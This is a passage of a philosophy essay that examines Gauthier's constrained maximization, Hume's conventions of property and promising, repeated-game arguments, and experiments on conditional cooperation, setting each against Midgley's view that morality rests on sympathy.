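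Unlike Dawkins's Grudger, a constrained maximizer tries to judge what a stranger is like before she deals with him. She also differs from someone who cooperates only because he will meet the same people again. McClennen (1988) notes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that a straightforward maximizer may cooperate for most of a long series of dealings but will cheat in the last one if he knows it is the last. A constrained maximizer who trusts her partner will not cheat even then.

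Gauthier asked which of these dispositions a self-interested person would choose to have. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) describes him as comparing two rival arguments about people who are *transparent*, meaning that everyone can see everyone else's dispositions. Gauthier rejects the argument for being straightforward, which repeats the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs are 3 for cheating a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated, cheating seems better whatever other people do.

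Gauthier answered that what other people do depends on what you are like. Constrained maximizers cooperate only with those who share their disposition, so a transparent cheat never gets the chance to cheat them. The 3 and the 0 disappear, and the choice between dispositions has these payoffs:

| | Other is constrained | Other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **You are constrained** | 2 each | 1 each |
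| **You are straightforward** | 1 each | 1 each |

If people can see each other's dispositions, you do better by being constrained when the other person is constrained too, and no worse when he isn't. But this depends on how people respond to the dispositions they see. In a valley of bandits who beat anyone they recognise as honest, a transparent person would be wiser to become a bandit. Where people simply refuse to deal with cheats, Gauthier's reasoning looks correct, because a constrained maximizer gives up the gains from cheating but gets opportunities to cooperate that cheats don't.

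### How well people must read each other

Real people can hide what they are like. Gauthier supposed that they are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not infallibly. Constraint then benefits an agent only if people are good enough at telling whom to trust, and how good they need to be depends on the payoffs.

Let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and let *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one. When a constrained maximizer meets another, she gets 2 with probability *p* and otherwise 1, which averages 1 + *p*. When she meets a straightforward maximizer, she gets 0 with probability *q* and otherwise 1, which averages 1 − *q*. She can therefore expect

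*r*(1 + *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one gets 3 with probability *q* and otherwise 1, which averages 1 + 2*q*. He always gets 1 from people like himself. He can therefore expect

*r*(1 + 2*q*) + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*rq*.

Constraint pays when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*, or in other words when *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by *rq* gives the condition

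*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, *p* must be more than three times *q*. The table gives three cases.

| *r* | *p* | *q* | *p*/*q* | *p*/*q* must exceed | Constrained expects | Straightforward expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 11 | 0.91 | 1.04 |

In the top row, cheats exploit constrained people in a fifth of their meetings, but constrained people still do better than cheats. If the cheats succeed twice as often, cheating becomes the better choice, even though constrained people recognise each other just as well as before. In the bottom row, people are as perceptive as in the top row, but only a tenth of them are constrained, and those few do worse than if they had refused to cooperate with anyone. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, constraint becomes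 the better choice only once constrained people make up a little under 29 per cent of the population. Even when nearly everybody is constrained, *p* has to be more than twice *q* for constraint to be the better choice.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation, as when two constrained maximizers meet and only one recognises the other. With the payoffs used here, this does not change the condition. Cooperating always lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other person's by 2, so if each recognises the other with probability *p*, each still expects 1 + *p*.

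Franssen's more damaging objection was that the calculation may apply only to one person who joins a population of people who follow fixed rules rather than choosing rationally. Such a newcomer can take *r* as given. If everyone is choosing a disposition at the same time, *r* depends on what they all choose, so each has to guess what the others will do. People who would all be happy to be honest if the others were might then remain cheats because none of them can count on the rest. Hobbes's people of modest ambitions had the same problem. Gauthier's argument therefore gives people a good reason to stay in an honest society but a much weaker reason to start one.

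The other two quantities can also change, because honest people have an interest in becoming better judges of character, and cheats in becoming better actors. Gauthier needs honest people to stay well ahead, and we can find out whether they do only from evidence, not from an argument about rationality.

### Fair shares and a fair start

A disposition to keep fair agreements is useful only if people can tell which agreements are fair. Gauthier treated this as a problem about rational bargaining. Each bargainer compares what he would get if the talks failed with the most he could get from cooperation without leaving anyone else worse off than if the talks had failed. The difference is his stake in the bargain, and his *relative concession* is the fraction of that stake he would give up under a proposal. According to Gauthier's principle of *minimax relative concession*, bargainers should choose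 the outcome in which the largest relative concession anyone makes is as small as possible.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 without an agreement. One player's best possible deal would let him cheat half the time while the other always cooperated. He would average 2.5 and she would average 1, the least she would accept. His stake is the 1.5 he would gain over having no agreement. Mutual cooperation gives him 2, so he concedes 0.5, which is a third of his stake, and she likewise concedes a third of hers. Any deal that was better for him would require her to concede more than a third.

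The principle does not require equal gains. Suppose Anna and Ben can afford to dig only one well. A well beside Anna's field would be worth 60 to her and nothing to Ben, while a well beside Ben's field would be worth 30 to him and nothing to Anna. If they toss a coin to decide where to dig, her expected gain is 30 and his is 15. Anna's expected gain is twice Ben's, but each gives up half of the most they could have gained, and under any other arrangement one of them would give up more than half.

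Gregory Kavka tested the principle with the Inequality Glutton, a character who wants to have more than other people. A bargain that gives weight to this wish will produce results that few would call fair. Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, suspects that other people would not find it worthwhile to cooperate with a Glutton until he stopped wanting to have more than they do. That answer is reasonable if they have other partners to choose from.

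No rule for dividing gains will produce a fair result from an unfair start. Suppose a master offers to put away his whip if his slaves will go on working for slightly better food. Everyone gains compared with slavery. But once the whip is gone, the slaves have no reason to keep a bargain they accepted only because of it. Gauthier therefore limited what people may bring to a bargain by adapting a condition that John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, had placed on taking property from nature. Lehning (1990) reports in *Right Constraints?* that this *Lockean proviso* "prohibits worsening the situation of others" unless this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own.

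Gauthier distinguished worsening a person's situation from failing to improve it, roughly by comparing it with what that person could have expected in the other's absence. A man who pushes a stranger into a river breaks the proviso, but a man who walks past a stranger already drowning does not, although most of us would think him a monster. The proviso rules out force and fraud but does not require kindness. It also appeals only to those who want the willing cooperation of the people they might otherwise rob, which matters when some people have little to offer.

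### When cheating would pay

Even if it is in someone's interest to be a constrained maximizer, it might still be irrational to act like one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber cannot coerce him by threatening his family. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though his actions under its influence are irrational.

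MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, made a related objection. Gauthier defined rational action as whatever best satisfies the agent's present preferences, and the farmer whose barn is full would best satisfy his by staying at home. Yet Gauthier also held that a constrained maximizer cooperates rationally and voluntarily, while knowing "that one is not choosing the maximizing action". MacIntosh thought that Gauthier could not hold both views, and that the problem lay in what kind of thing the constrained maximizer's disposition is.

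The disposition might be a mechanism, such as an ingrained habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes a person cooperate whatever she prefers at the time. She may have been rational to acquire it, but when she acts on it she resembles Parfit's man under the drug. Alternatively, it might be a new preference. She has come to want to cooperate with people who want the same, and wants this more than the proceeds of cheating. Her cooperation is then voluntary and rational, but nothing constrains her, because she is doing what she most wants.

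A defender of Gauthier can say that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. MacIntosh answered that, by the same standard, the farmer should drop his disposition once his neighbour has helped him, because he would then gain by dropping it. Zenzinger suggests that Gauthier needs the further premise that it is rational to give up the *ability* to change one's disposition, since nobody would trust a person who could change hers at will. But this shows only that it is useful to be unable to cheat. The farmer may have been glad to bind himself in spring and still have no reason to keep the agreement in September.

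MacIntosh's own solution was to accept that the disposition is a preference. A self-interested person who sees that others will cooperate only with people who want to cooperate has a reason to become someone who wants to, and so to stop being an egoist. This does not expose him to exploitation, because he wants to cooperate only with people who have the same preference. Two such people will not wait for each other forever, since each responds to what the other wants rather than to what the other has already done.

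However, people usually can't acquire a preference just because it would be useful. Someone offered a thousand pounds to prefer turnips to chocolate would have an excellent reason to change their preference but no obvious way to do it. MacIntosh limited his solution to people who are psychologically able to develop the new preference if they have good reason to. He thought anyone else would have to rely on the mechanism, and would then cooperate, but not rationally or freely.

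McClennen tried to do without both mechanisms and manufactured wants. His *resolute* agent chooses the best plan available to her and later carries it out because it was her plan. Her preferences among actions depend on what she has resolved to do, even if she would still prefer the result of cheating when she considers results alone. McClennen thought it might be misleading to call her constrained, since she never acts against her preferences among the available actions. He argued that rational people who know each other to be rational "owe it to themselves to choose cooperatively", because each of them gains by it.

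MacIntosh was not convinced, and asked why someone who still wants the shortest possible prison sentence should stick to her resolution. McClennen can reply that people who reopen every decision at the moment of temptation do worse by their own standards than people who don't. That is true, but it again defends a policy without showing that the individual act is rational. The disagreement is about whether a theory of rationality should judge single acts or whole ways of choosing, so more information about payoffs won't settle it.

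Gauthier later stopped describing his cooperators as maximizers who restrain themselves. In "Twenty-Five On" (2013), he held that rational people who interact aim at Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, rather than directly at the largest possible payoff for each. On this view, it is not irrational for them sometimes to take less than they could have got. This removes the gap between the rational disposition and the rational act, but the Foole can now refuse the starting point. *Morals by Agreement* tried to lead him to justice from a view of reason he already held. The revised theory starts from a view of reason that makes cooperation rational, and it gives him no reason of his own to adopt that view.

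The essay collection *Hobbes & Political Contractarianism* contains a similar answer on Hobbes's behalf, that "individual benefit is greater among covenant keepers than breakers". This is surely correct as a comparison between two societies, but a pickpocket can accept it without becoming honest, since he too would rather be among honest people.

### The charge of coldness

The bargainers in Gauthier's theory are non-tuists, meaning that they take no interest in one another. They are there to test the rules, as an engineer might test a bridge with a load much heavier than the usual traffic. The rules have what Gauthier called "a non-tuistic rationale", but, as Morris quotes him, it does not follow that they bind only non-tuists. A natural complaint is that the theory is about people who would visit a dying friend because they benefit from being someone who keeps promises, and such people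 seem to have misunderstood friendship. Gauthier replied that he was not describing people at all.

Gauthier had several reasons for making the test so severe. He wanted to answer the Foole without assuming that people feel too guilty to cheat. Morris reports that Gauthier also worried, in conversation, about counting some people's interests twice. If Anna cares about Ben, Ben's good enters the bargain through both his demands and hers, which puts a person nobody cares about at a disadvantage. Morris himself adds that a justification of morality goes deeper if it does not take for granted feelings that morality has helped to form.

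I think the best of these reasons concerns people who love too generously. A woman who adores her husband may happily do all the housework and earn most of the money. Her contentment doesn't show that the arrangement is fair, and one test is whether she would accept it if she didn't love him. Gauthier claimed that his constraints address a concern he found in feminist thought, "that sociability not be a basis for exploitation". Midgley's defence of the affections offers no equally clear test for this kind of unfairness.

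Gauthier also expected feelings to develop around rules that pass the test. People who see that a practice treats them fairly may come to value taking part in it for its own sake, and he thought society would train them to feel guilty if they cheated. He claimed that we must be able to show how our moral feelings *could* have arisen this way if they are to be more than "dysfunctional feelings of which we should be well rid", but not that they actually did. He thought love and friendship could flourish among people who owe each other only fair dealing, because such people are free to choose whom to care about. Late in life he still took the individual as his starting point, and he titled a 2016 essay "A Society of Individuals".

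The American philosopher Laurence Thomas objected to this order of argument in *Rationality and Affectivity* (1988). Philosophers who use it first prove that perfectly selfish people have reason to accept moral rules. They then infer that people capable of affection have at least as much reason, and remark that affection makes the rules easier to accept. Thomas denied that one can add affection afterwards like this. He drew on Aristotle's discussion of actions people choose only under pressure. A captain who throws cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm acts rationally, but he would keep the cargo if he could. A non-tuist who accepts moral rules is arguably in the same position. Gauthier himself admitted that a purely economic man would no longer have any reason to be fair if he had the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible in Plato's story.

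Thomas also suggested that a population of non-tuists would be unstable, because a mutant altruist would do well in it, at least up to a point. He compared the altruist to a dove among hawks in one of Dawkins's models. But the dove does well there by running away from fights, whereas an altruist gives something up to help others. Among Dawkins's Cheats, a lone Sucker does worse than its neighbours.

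Another difficulty for Gauthier comes from his own idea of translucency. If people give themselves away by blushing, hesitating or looking miserable after a lie, then feelings are part of what allows others to trust them. A person with no such feelings might be very hard to read, and he would then gain less from constraint. In that case Gauthier's argument succeeds only if people already feel affection, or at least guilt, which supports Thomas. The feeling need not be sympathy, though, since a man can blush at being caught in a lie without caring about the person he lied to.

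### How far this answers Midgley

Gauthier does not dispute Midgley's most modest claim, that human morality did not arise from egoism. He offered a justification of morality and said he was not describing its origins.

Gauthier can reply to Midgley's bolder claim that egoists who merely fear one another could never produce a common morality. Midgley considered fear and calculation as the alternatives to sympathy, but a constrained maximizer acts from neither when she keeps a promise she could safely break. If people have agreed to help punish thieves and a thief is about to leave the district for good, a simple egoist will stay at home, while a constrained maximizer who expects the others to help will do so too, because she agreed to. A group of constrained maximizers could therefore uphold a common standard without a sovereign or any concern for the victim.

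Midgley could fairly ask where the first constrained maximizers came from, since honesty is not advantageous until enough people are honest. Families and friends are an obvious answer, because people who grew up together tend to know each other well and deal honestly. That fits her history of morality, but it makes sympathy a convenient beginning rather than a necessary one. She could also point out that, if MacIntosh is right, these people have stopped being egoists by the time they can be trusted. This point counts in her favor, but the wish they have acquired is to deal fairly with others who do the same, and a person can have that wish without being moved by anyone's suffering. So Gauthier gives good grounds for doubting that common standards require active sympathy, though he does not show that people who remain egoists throughout could share them.

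Midgley's most ambitious claim, that morality can occur only among naturally social beings, is harder to judge by Gauthier's argument. Morris notes that Gauthier tends not to distinguish sociability, or taking pleasure in company, from concern for other people's interests. Gauthier's bargainers need neither, but they do need to be able to tell whether others are honest, which human beings learn through years of watching faces and listening to gossip. A clever octopus that had always lived alone might not know how to recognise an honest partner or show that it was one. By Gauthier's reasoning, it would then be unwise to cooperate. Unsociable creatures would need some other reliable way of finding out who will keep an agreement. The philosopher Peter Danielson later gave computer programs one such way by letting them inspect each other's code.

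## Norms that grow from repeated dealings

Gauthier's argument does not explain how an honest society could begin. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) had described one way more than two hundred years earlier. He thought people could come to respect each other's property and keep their word without first making a contract or caring about the strangers they dealt with. They would learn from experience that doing so suited them, and each would continue because the others did.

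### Rowers and property

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume first asked how people establish the rules of justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property. He then asked, as a separate question, why they think it virtuous to keep those rules.

Hume thought the main obstacle to living together was that people could not count on keeping their possessions. Nobody can steal another person's peace of mind, and he thought that a man who injures his neighbour's body gets no use out of it. But a sack of corn is as useful to a thief as to its owner, and there is never enough corn to satisfy everyone.

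Hume thought affection added to this obstacle. He said it was rare to meet anyone whose kind affections, taken together, did not outweigh the selfish ones, and he pointed to husbands who spent most of their fortunes on their wives and children. But a man who adores his children has more reason to take a stranger's corn. Hume therefore concluded that such generosity is "almost as contrary" to large societies as selfishness is. Our untutored moral ideas don't correct this partiality, because we blame a man who puts a stranger before his own family.

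This is awkward for Midgley, who traced common standards to social affections that intelligence gradually widens. Hume also looked to "the judgment and understanding" for a remedy, but he thought kindness to strangers was too weak to restrain the love of gain. He thought only the love of gain could restrain itself, once people noticed they would acquire more by leaving each other's goods alone than by fighting over them.

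The result is a convention in which I leave your goods alone provided that you leave mine alone, you do likewise, and each of us knows that the other sees the advantage. Neither of us needs to promise anything. Hume compared us to two men rowing a boat, who pull together "tho' they have never given promises to each other". The rule about possessions takes hold slowly, as people suffer the consequences of breaking it and become more confident that others have learned the same lesson. Hume thought that languages developed in the same way, and that gold and silver became money in the same way.

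The rowers have an easier problem than the owners, because a rower who stops pulling only sends the boat round in circles, while a man who steals a sheep gains a sheep. Hume admitted that a single just act can be bad for the person who does it, and even for the public, as when a good man repays a fortune to a miser, but he argued that everyone still gains from the whole system. That alone won't stop a thief who expects the system to survive one theft, so he must also have something to lose himself.

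Hume thought that sexual attraction and love of children had brought people together before they could have worked out the benefits of society, and that every parent has to make rules about possessions to keep peace among the children. He called the state of nature a "mere philosophical fiction". His account therefore does not start from solitary egoists, and it is compatible with most of Midgley's history of morality. It differs from hers on what makes strangers respect each other's property. Hume said that here it did not matter whether human nature was good or wicked, because self-interest would make people social even if it were a vice.

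### Promises without kindness

In *Of the obligation of promises*, Hume gave the thief something to lose. He imagined two neighbours whose corn ripens on different days. Both would gain by working together on both harvests. But neither has any kindness for the other, and whoever helps first would have to rely on the other's gratitude. So each works alone, and both lose part of their crop.

The neighbours can escape this if one learns to help the other "without bearing him any real kindness", because he expects the other to return the service in the hope of receiving more. The second neighbour then does his part because he foresees what will happen if he refuses. Friends can help each other without this calculation. Hume thought that people invented promises for dealings with everyone else, and that a person who says "I promise" accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks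 the promise.

Hobbes thought people needed the threat of force to make them keep covenants, but in Hume's account neighbours cooperate because they expect to need each other's help at the next harvest. This account also explains why Hume would not found society on a promise, since a promise has no force until people have a convention of keeping promises.

### How long the dealings must last

Game theorists later worked out when this penalty is enough. With the payoffs used for Hobbes, a player gets 3 for cheating a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated. Suppose that two players meet repeatedly, with a chance *δ* of another round after each one. Both follow the grim strategy, which means that each cooperates until the other defects, and then always defects.

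If both keep cooperating, each can expect a total of

2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*).

A player who defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later round, which gives

3 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Cooperating is at least as good when 2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, or

*δ* ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

A cheat gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which is 1 when *δ* is a half. So if another meeting is more likely than not, a purely selfish player does better by cooperating with a grim one.

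The threat is believable because a player loses nothing by carrying it out. Once one player has decided never to cooperate again, the other does best to defect too. But the threat works only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round, so they would have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round.

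The English economist Ken Binmore uses the same four payoffs in a lecture on his book *Natural Justice* (2005). *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) describes diamond traders in Antwerp who hand each other stones to examine without a written contract. Traders suspected of cheating are permanently excluded from the market. People who see each other every day seldom go so far, but they may greet an offender a little more gruffly or turn slightly away from him. In hunter-gatherer bands, according to Binmore, people first laugh at an offender, then stop talking to him, and expel him only if he persists. He adds that academics treat unorthodox colleagues in much the same way.

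Gauthier would say that these people show no real restraint. Binmore would agree and see nothing wrong with that. He dismisses attempts to prove that cooperation is rational in a single prisoner's dilemma, and compares the problem to asking why strong swimmers drown with their feet set in concrete. In his view, human beings could never have become social animals if their lives had consisted mostly of such games.

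### Too many stable patterns

The grim strategy can also support unfair arrangements. Suppose Adam and Eve help each other every year, except that every third year Eve, who comes from a grander family, accepts Adam's help and gives none. Over three years Adam gets 2, 2 and 0, an average of 1⅓, while Eve gets 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2⅓. If either breaks the pattern, they never help each other again, and each gets 1 a year. With a 90 per cent chance of another year, Adam still does better by accepting this than by refusing to help, even in a year when Eve does nothing. The arrangement would therefore look peaceful and settled to a visitor.

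This is an instance of the folk theorem, a general result that several game theorists reached independently in the early 1950s. Roughly, patient players who can observe each other's conduct can sustain any pattern of behavior that gives each of them at least as much as they could secure if the others did their worst. In this game that minimum is 1. The theorem shows that selfish people can cooperate, but it does not determine which of the many possible patterns they will follow. They may not cooperate at all, since universal defection is stable too.

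The American philosopher Brian Skyrms studied how populations come to follow one pattern rather than another. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), he considered pairs of people who divide a cake by each claiming a share. If the two claims add up to more than the cake, neither person gets anything. Claims that do well become more common, because people inherit or imitate them. A population in which everyone claims half is stable, but so is one in which half the people claim a third and the rest claim two thirds. The modest people always get their third. The greedy ones get two thirds when they meet a modest person and nothing when they meet each other, which also averages a third. A newcomer who claims half gets it from the modest but gets nothing when paired with the greedy. That averages a quarter, so the practice of claiming half dies out.

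Skyrms stressed that this can change if people tend to meet others like themselves. Suppose a fixed proportion of everyone's meetings are with their own kind and the rest are random. Newcomers who claim half always succeed with each other. With claims of these sizes, they do better than both the greedy and the modest once that proportion is above one sixth. They can do so without knowing what fairness is or caring about it.

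The same point helps explain how honest dealing could begin. If there is a three in four chance of another round after each one, players meet four times on average. Their expected totals are as follows.

| | Other plays grim | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You play grim** | 8 | 3 |
| **You always defect** | 6 | 4 |

It is now best to do whatever the other player does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. A grim player who meets people at random does better than a defector if more than a third of the population is grim. In general the proportion has to be above (1 − *δ*)/*δ*, so if the chance of another round is nine in ten, anything above one in nine is enough. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2003), Skyrms examined what happens when people deal mostly with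 neighbours or choose their own partners. A small group of cooperators can then do well among themselves and spread, even if cooperators are very rare in the population. Such a group could naturally start in Hume's families.

People stuck in the bad pattern can't escape it just by talking. Binmore points out that Adam would like Eve to cooperate whatever he plans to do himself. In the table above, her cooperation raises his payoff from 3 to 8 if he is honest, and from 4 to 6 if he isn't. So he will promise to cooperate in either case, which gives Eve no reason to believe him.

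### Binmore on fairness

Binmore thinks human beings evolved a way of choosing among stable patterns, and that we call it fairness. He takes the idea from John Rawls, an American philosopher who asked what rules people would accept if they did not know which member of society they would be. Rawls called this imaginary situation the original position. Binmore believes people use a rough version of it, without thinking, to settle small matters such as who goes through a door first or whose turn it is to wash up.

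In his story about where they got it, two foragers hunt separately and sometimes come home with nothing. Both would be safer if whoever was lucky shared with the other. When they settle how much to share, neither knows who will be lucky on a given day, so each has to consider what it would be like to be in either position. Vampire bats have a similar arrangement. A bat that finds no blood for several nights will die, but roostmates, including unrelated ones, bring up blood for a hungry bat that has fed them before.

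To get from this insurance to the original position, Adam has to imagine being Eve rather than himself on an unlucky day. Binmore suggests that people first learned to do this in families, where natural selection favours animals that count a relative's welfare as a fraction of their own, such as an eighth for a full cousin. People then began, he suggests, to treat outsiders as honorary relatives. The weight they give to each person's gains depends on habits they pick up by imitation. Seabright (2006), in an essay on Binmore's book, explains that on this account people pass on norms through education, persuasion and emulation, and success in competition between societies determines which norms spread fastest.

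Adam needs empathy for this exercise. He must be able to judge whether it is worse to be Eve with a small share than Adam with a large one, but he needn't feel sorry for her. Midgley described the Golden Rule as sympathy made general. Binmore treats it as a simplified version of the original position, which people with no concern for each other could use to avoid a fight. Sympathy still has a role in his account, since concern for relatives gave people their first practice in comparing one person's good with another's. But his account implies that strangers could share a standard of fairness without extending that concern to one another.

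In his reply to the lecture, the economist Robert Sugden doubted that people do anything so elaborate. When two cars reach a crossroads, the driver who got there first goes first. Sugden follows this rule because he expects other drivers to follow it, and for the same reason he regards a driver who pushes in as unfair. He doesn't have to imagine being the other driver. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and works in many places. Binmore agreed that norms develop gradually, but answered that Rawls had found something real about fairness in particular. He noted that Skyrms, like Sugden, sees nothing special about fairness norms.

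Sugden's explanation is simpler and seems right for crossroads, but Binmore offers a way to test his own. If all fairness norms share a deep structure, then what people consider fair should vary with need, effort, ability and social status in the same way in every well-established society, even if the exact shares differ. Unrelated local habits would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

Herbert Gintis, another economist, made a different objection in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006). He argued that the patterns described by the folk theorem are not dynamically stable in games with several players, and that people keep to norms because evolution gave them an emotional commitment to reciprocity. The instability is a serious problem for larger groups. Adam can punish Eve by refusing to cooperate when there are only two of them, but in a village of two hundred his refusal would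 also affect the other 198 people.

Binmore also thinks that fairness only helps people settle on one way of balancing the power they already have, and doesn't protect them from power. In his view, their sense of who deserves how much reflects how power is already distributed. He thinks calling for an end to slavery in the ancient world would have been pointless, since even Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. In Eve's village, too, everyone may sincerely think it fair that she rests every third year.

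### When a custom becomes a morality

People could follow a stable pattern without thinking of it as a moral rule. Vampire bats refuse to feed roostmates that haven't shared food with them, but presumably no bat feels guilty about failing to share. In a moral community, people would also blame those who broke the rules and feel guilty when they broke them themselves.

Hume tried to explain this in his answer to his second question. People in a small society can easily see that they benefit from the rules. In a nation this is harder to see, and they may break a rule for some immediate gain. But they still notice when others act unjustly. Even a distant injustice that can't affect them displeases them, because they share the victims' uneasiness through sympathy, by which Hume means the passing of feelings from one person to another. They come to judge their own conduct in the same way, partly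 because they also share the feelings that others have about them. So self-interest is the original motive for establishing justice, and sympathy is the source of people's "moral approbation" of it.

Hume added that parents and politicians strengthen these feelings but could not have created them. If people had no natural moral feeling, words such as "honourable" would have meant no more to them than words in an unknown language. Midgley used nearly the same argument against the idea that words for kind motives refer to nothing real.

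Hume developed the point in the concluding section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He observed that a man who calls someone his enemy or his rival speaks the language of self-love, and nobody else has to agree with him. If he calls the same person vicious, he expects his listeners to share his disapproval, so he has to take up a point of view they all share. Greed can't provide that point of view, because satisfying one person's greed does nothing for another's. Hume thought that only a concern for humanity could, even one too weak "to move even a hand or finger".

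This version of Midgley's claim is more precise than her own. Selfish people could have common rules about property and promises, and the question is whether they could also share a *moral* view of someone who breaks them. A group of egoists might all agree that a thief is dangerous to people like themselves. They could post his description and refuse to trade with him. But they would have no reason to condemn, as most of us do, a tyrant who died a thousand years ago.

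Sugden's example of the driver suggests that blame requires less sympathy with others than Hume supposed. The driver resents anyone who pushes in, because he relied on the rule and the other driver took advantage of that. If everyone who follows a convention resents breaches that harm him, the group already has something like a shared sense of injury, without anyone feeling anything on behalf of others. Guilt is harder to explain in this way, because a driver who pushes in and gets home sooner has suffered no injury to resent.

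Hume also saw that self-interest doesn't always favour honesty. He imagined a *sensible knave*, who thinks honesty a good general rule but cheats whenever he can do so safely. The repeated game shows why he is hard to answer. With a nine in ten chance of another round each time, there are on average nine rounds still to come. Cheating gains him 1 now, but if the other player finds out, he loses 1 in each of those nine. He therefore does better by cheating when the chance of discovery is below one in nine, and he can be honest the rest of the time, provided he can recognise those occasions.

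Hume replied that honest people enjoy an inward peace that the knave gives up for "worthless toys and gewgaws". He also thought that knaves tend to overreach: they mean to cheat in moderation, but eventually give in to a temptation that ruins their reputation. But he admitted that it would be hard to find an answer that would satisfy someone who felt no reluctance to do wrong. Peter Millican, in *Hume's Ethics* (2023), considers it debatable whether Hume has a fully satisfactory answer.

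The knave is a less serious problem for Hume than the Foole is for Gauthier, because Hume was mainly explaining how the rules arise and why people approve of them, and a convention can survive a few discreet cheats. But if nobody felt any aversion to cheating, far more people would cheat, and people would have to spend much more effort watching each other.

### How people behave when cheating is safe

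If self-interest were people's only motive, they would stop cooperating once they were anonymous and sure never to meet again. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative*, tested this on 44 students in Zurich, in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each group member. If all four gave everything, each would end with 32 tokens. If three gave everything and one gave nothing, the three would end with 24 each and the free rider with 44. A selfish student should therefore give nothing, whatever the others do.

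The students played only once, and anonymously. Each made an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table with the amount they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, a die roll selected one member whose table would count for real money, so everyone had a reason to fill it in carefully.

Twenty-two of the 44 participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more. Thirteen were free riders, who gave nothing however much the others gave. Six gave more until the others were giving about half of their tokens, then gave less. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. The sample was small, but *Social preferences, beliefs, and the dynamics of free riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010) later reported similar proportions, with 55 per cent conditional cooperators and 23 per cent free riders.

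Ordinary altruism does not explain these tables well. As *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out, people who want to benefit others, or who enjoy giving, would give the same amount in this game whatever the others did. Most of the cooperators seem to have wanted to give roughly their share, and usually a little less. Only four matched the others exactly, and just 12 per cent of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues inferred that if such people played repeatedly, contributions would keep falling, because each person would give slightly less than the previous round's average. Contributions do usually fall in repeated versions of the game.

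Some of this generosity may be a mistake. *Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter, 2007) cites earlier experiments in which errors accounted for part of what people gave, and for the decline in giving as they gained experience. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West take this objection much further in *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments* (2016). They had people play with computers and told them so. Many still gave more when the computers gave more, although nobody can be fair or kind to a computer that gains nothing. The Zurich students had all answered ten questions about the payoffs correctly, but a person can do those sums and still not realise that giving nothing always pays best. The tables therefore probably overstate how many people will make a sacrifice for fairness.

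Binmore thinks people may make another kind of mistake, treating a single encounter as if it were one of many because they learned their habits among people they saw every day. On that view, the students were following a rule that usually served their interests but didn't in the laboratory.

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, measured altruism with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who has no say. The same people also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random noise. Those who had given more money cooperated more in versions where selfish players could not have sustained cooperation, but generosity made no detectable difference in versions where they could. Dreber and colleagues concluded that people cooperate in repeated games mainly to earn more in the long run.

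This fits Hume's division of labour rather well. Self-interest can explain why neighbours who expect to meet again cooperate, and kindness shows when self-interest gives them no reason to. But the experiment compared more generous people with less generous ones, so it can't show how a group would behave if none of its members had ever felt sympathy, guilt or affection.

### Punishing at one's own expense

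Cooperation in groups also depends on whether people are willing to punish free riders. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punished free riders heavily even when doing so cost them money and brought them no material benefit. The further someone fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished them.

In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter described an experiment that removed any chance of a future reward. They put 240 students into groups of four and changed the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. After seeing what the others had contributed, each student could pay 1 unit to take 3 away from another member. More than four fifths did so at least once. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't. The punishers gained nothing,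 because any improvement in a free rider's behaviour would benefit the strangers he met next. Many students reported that free riders made them angry.

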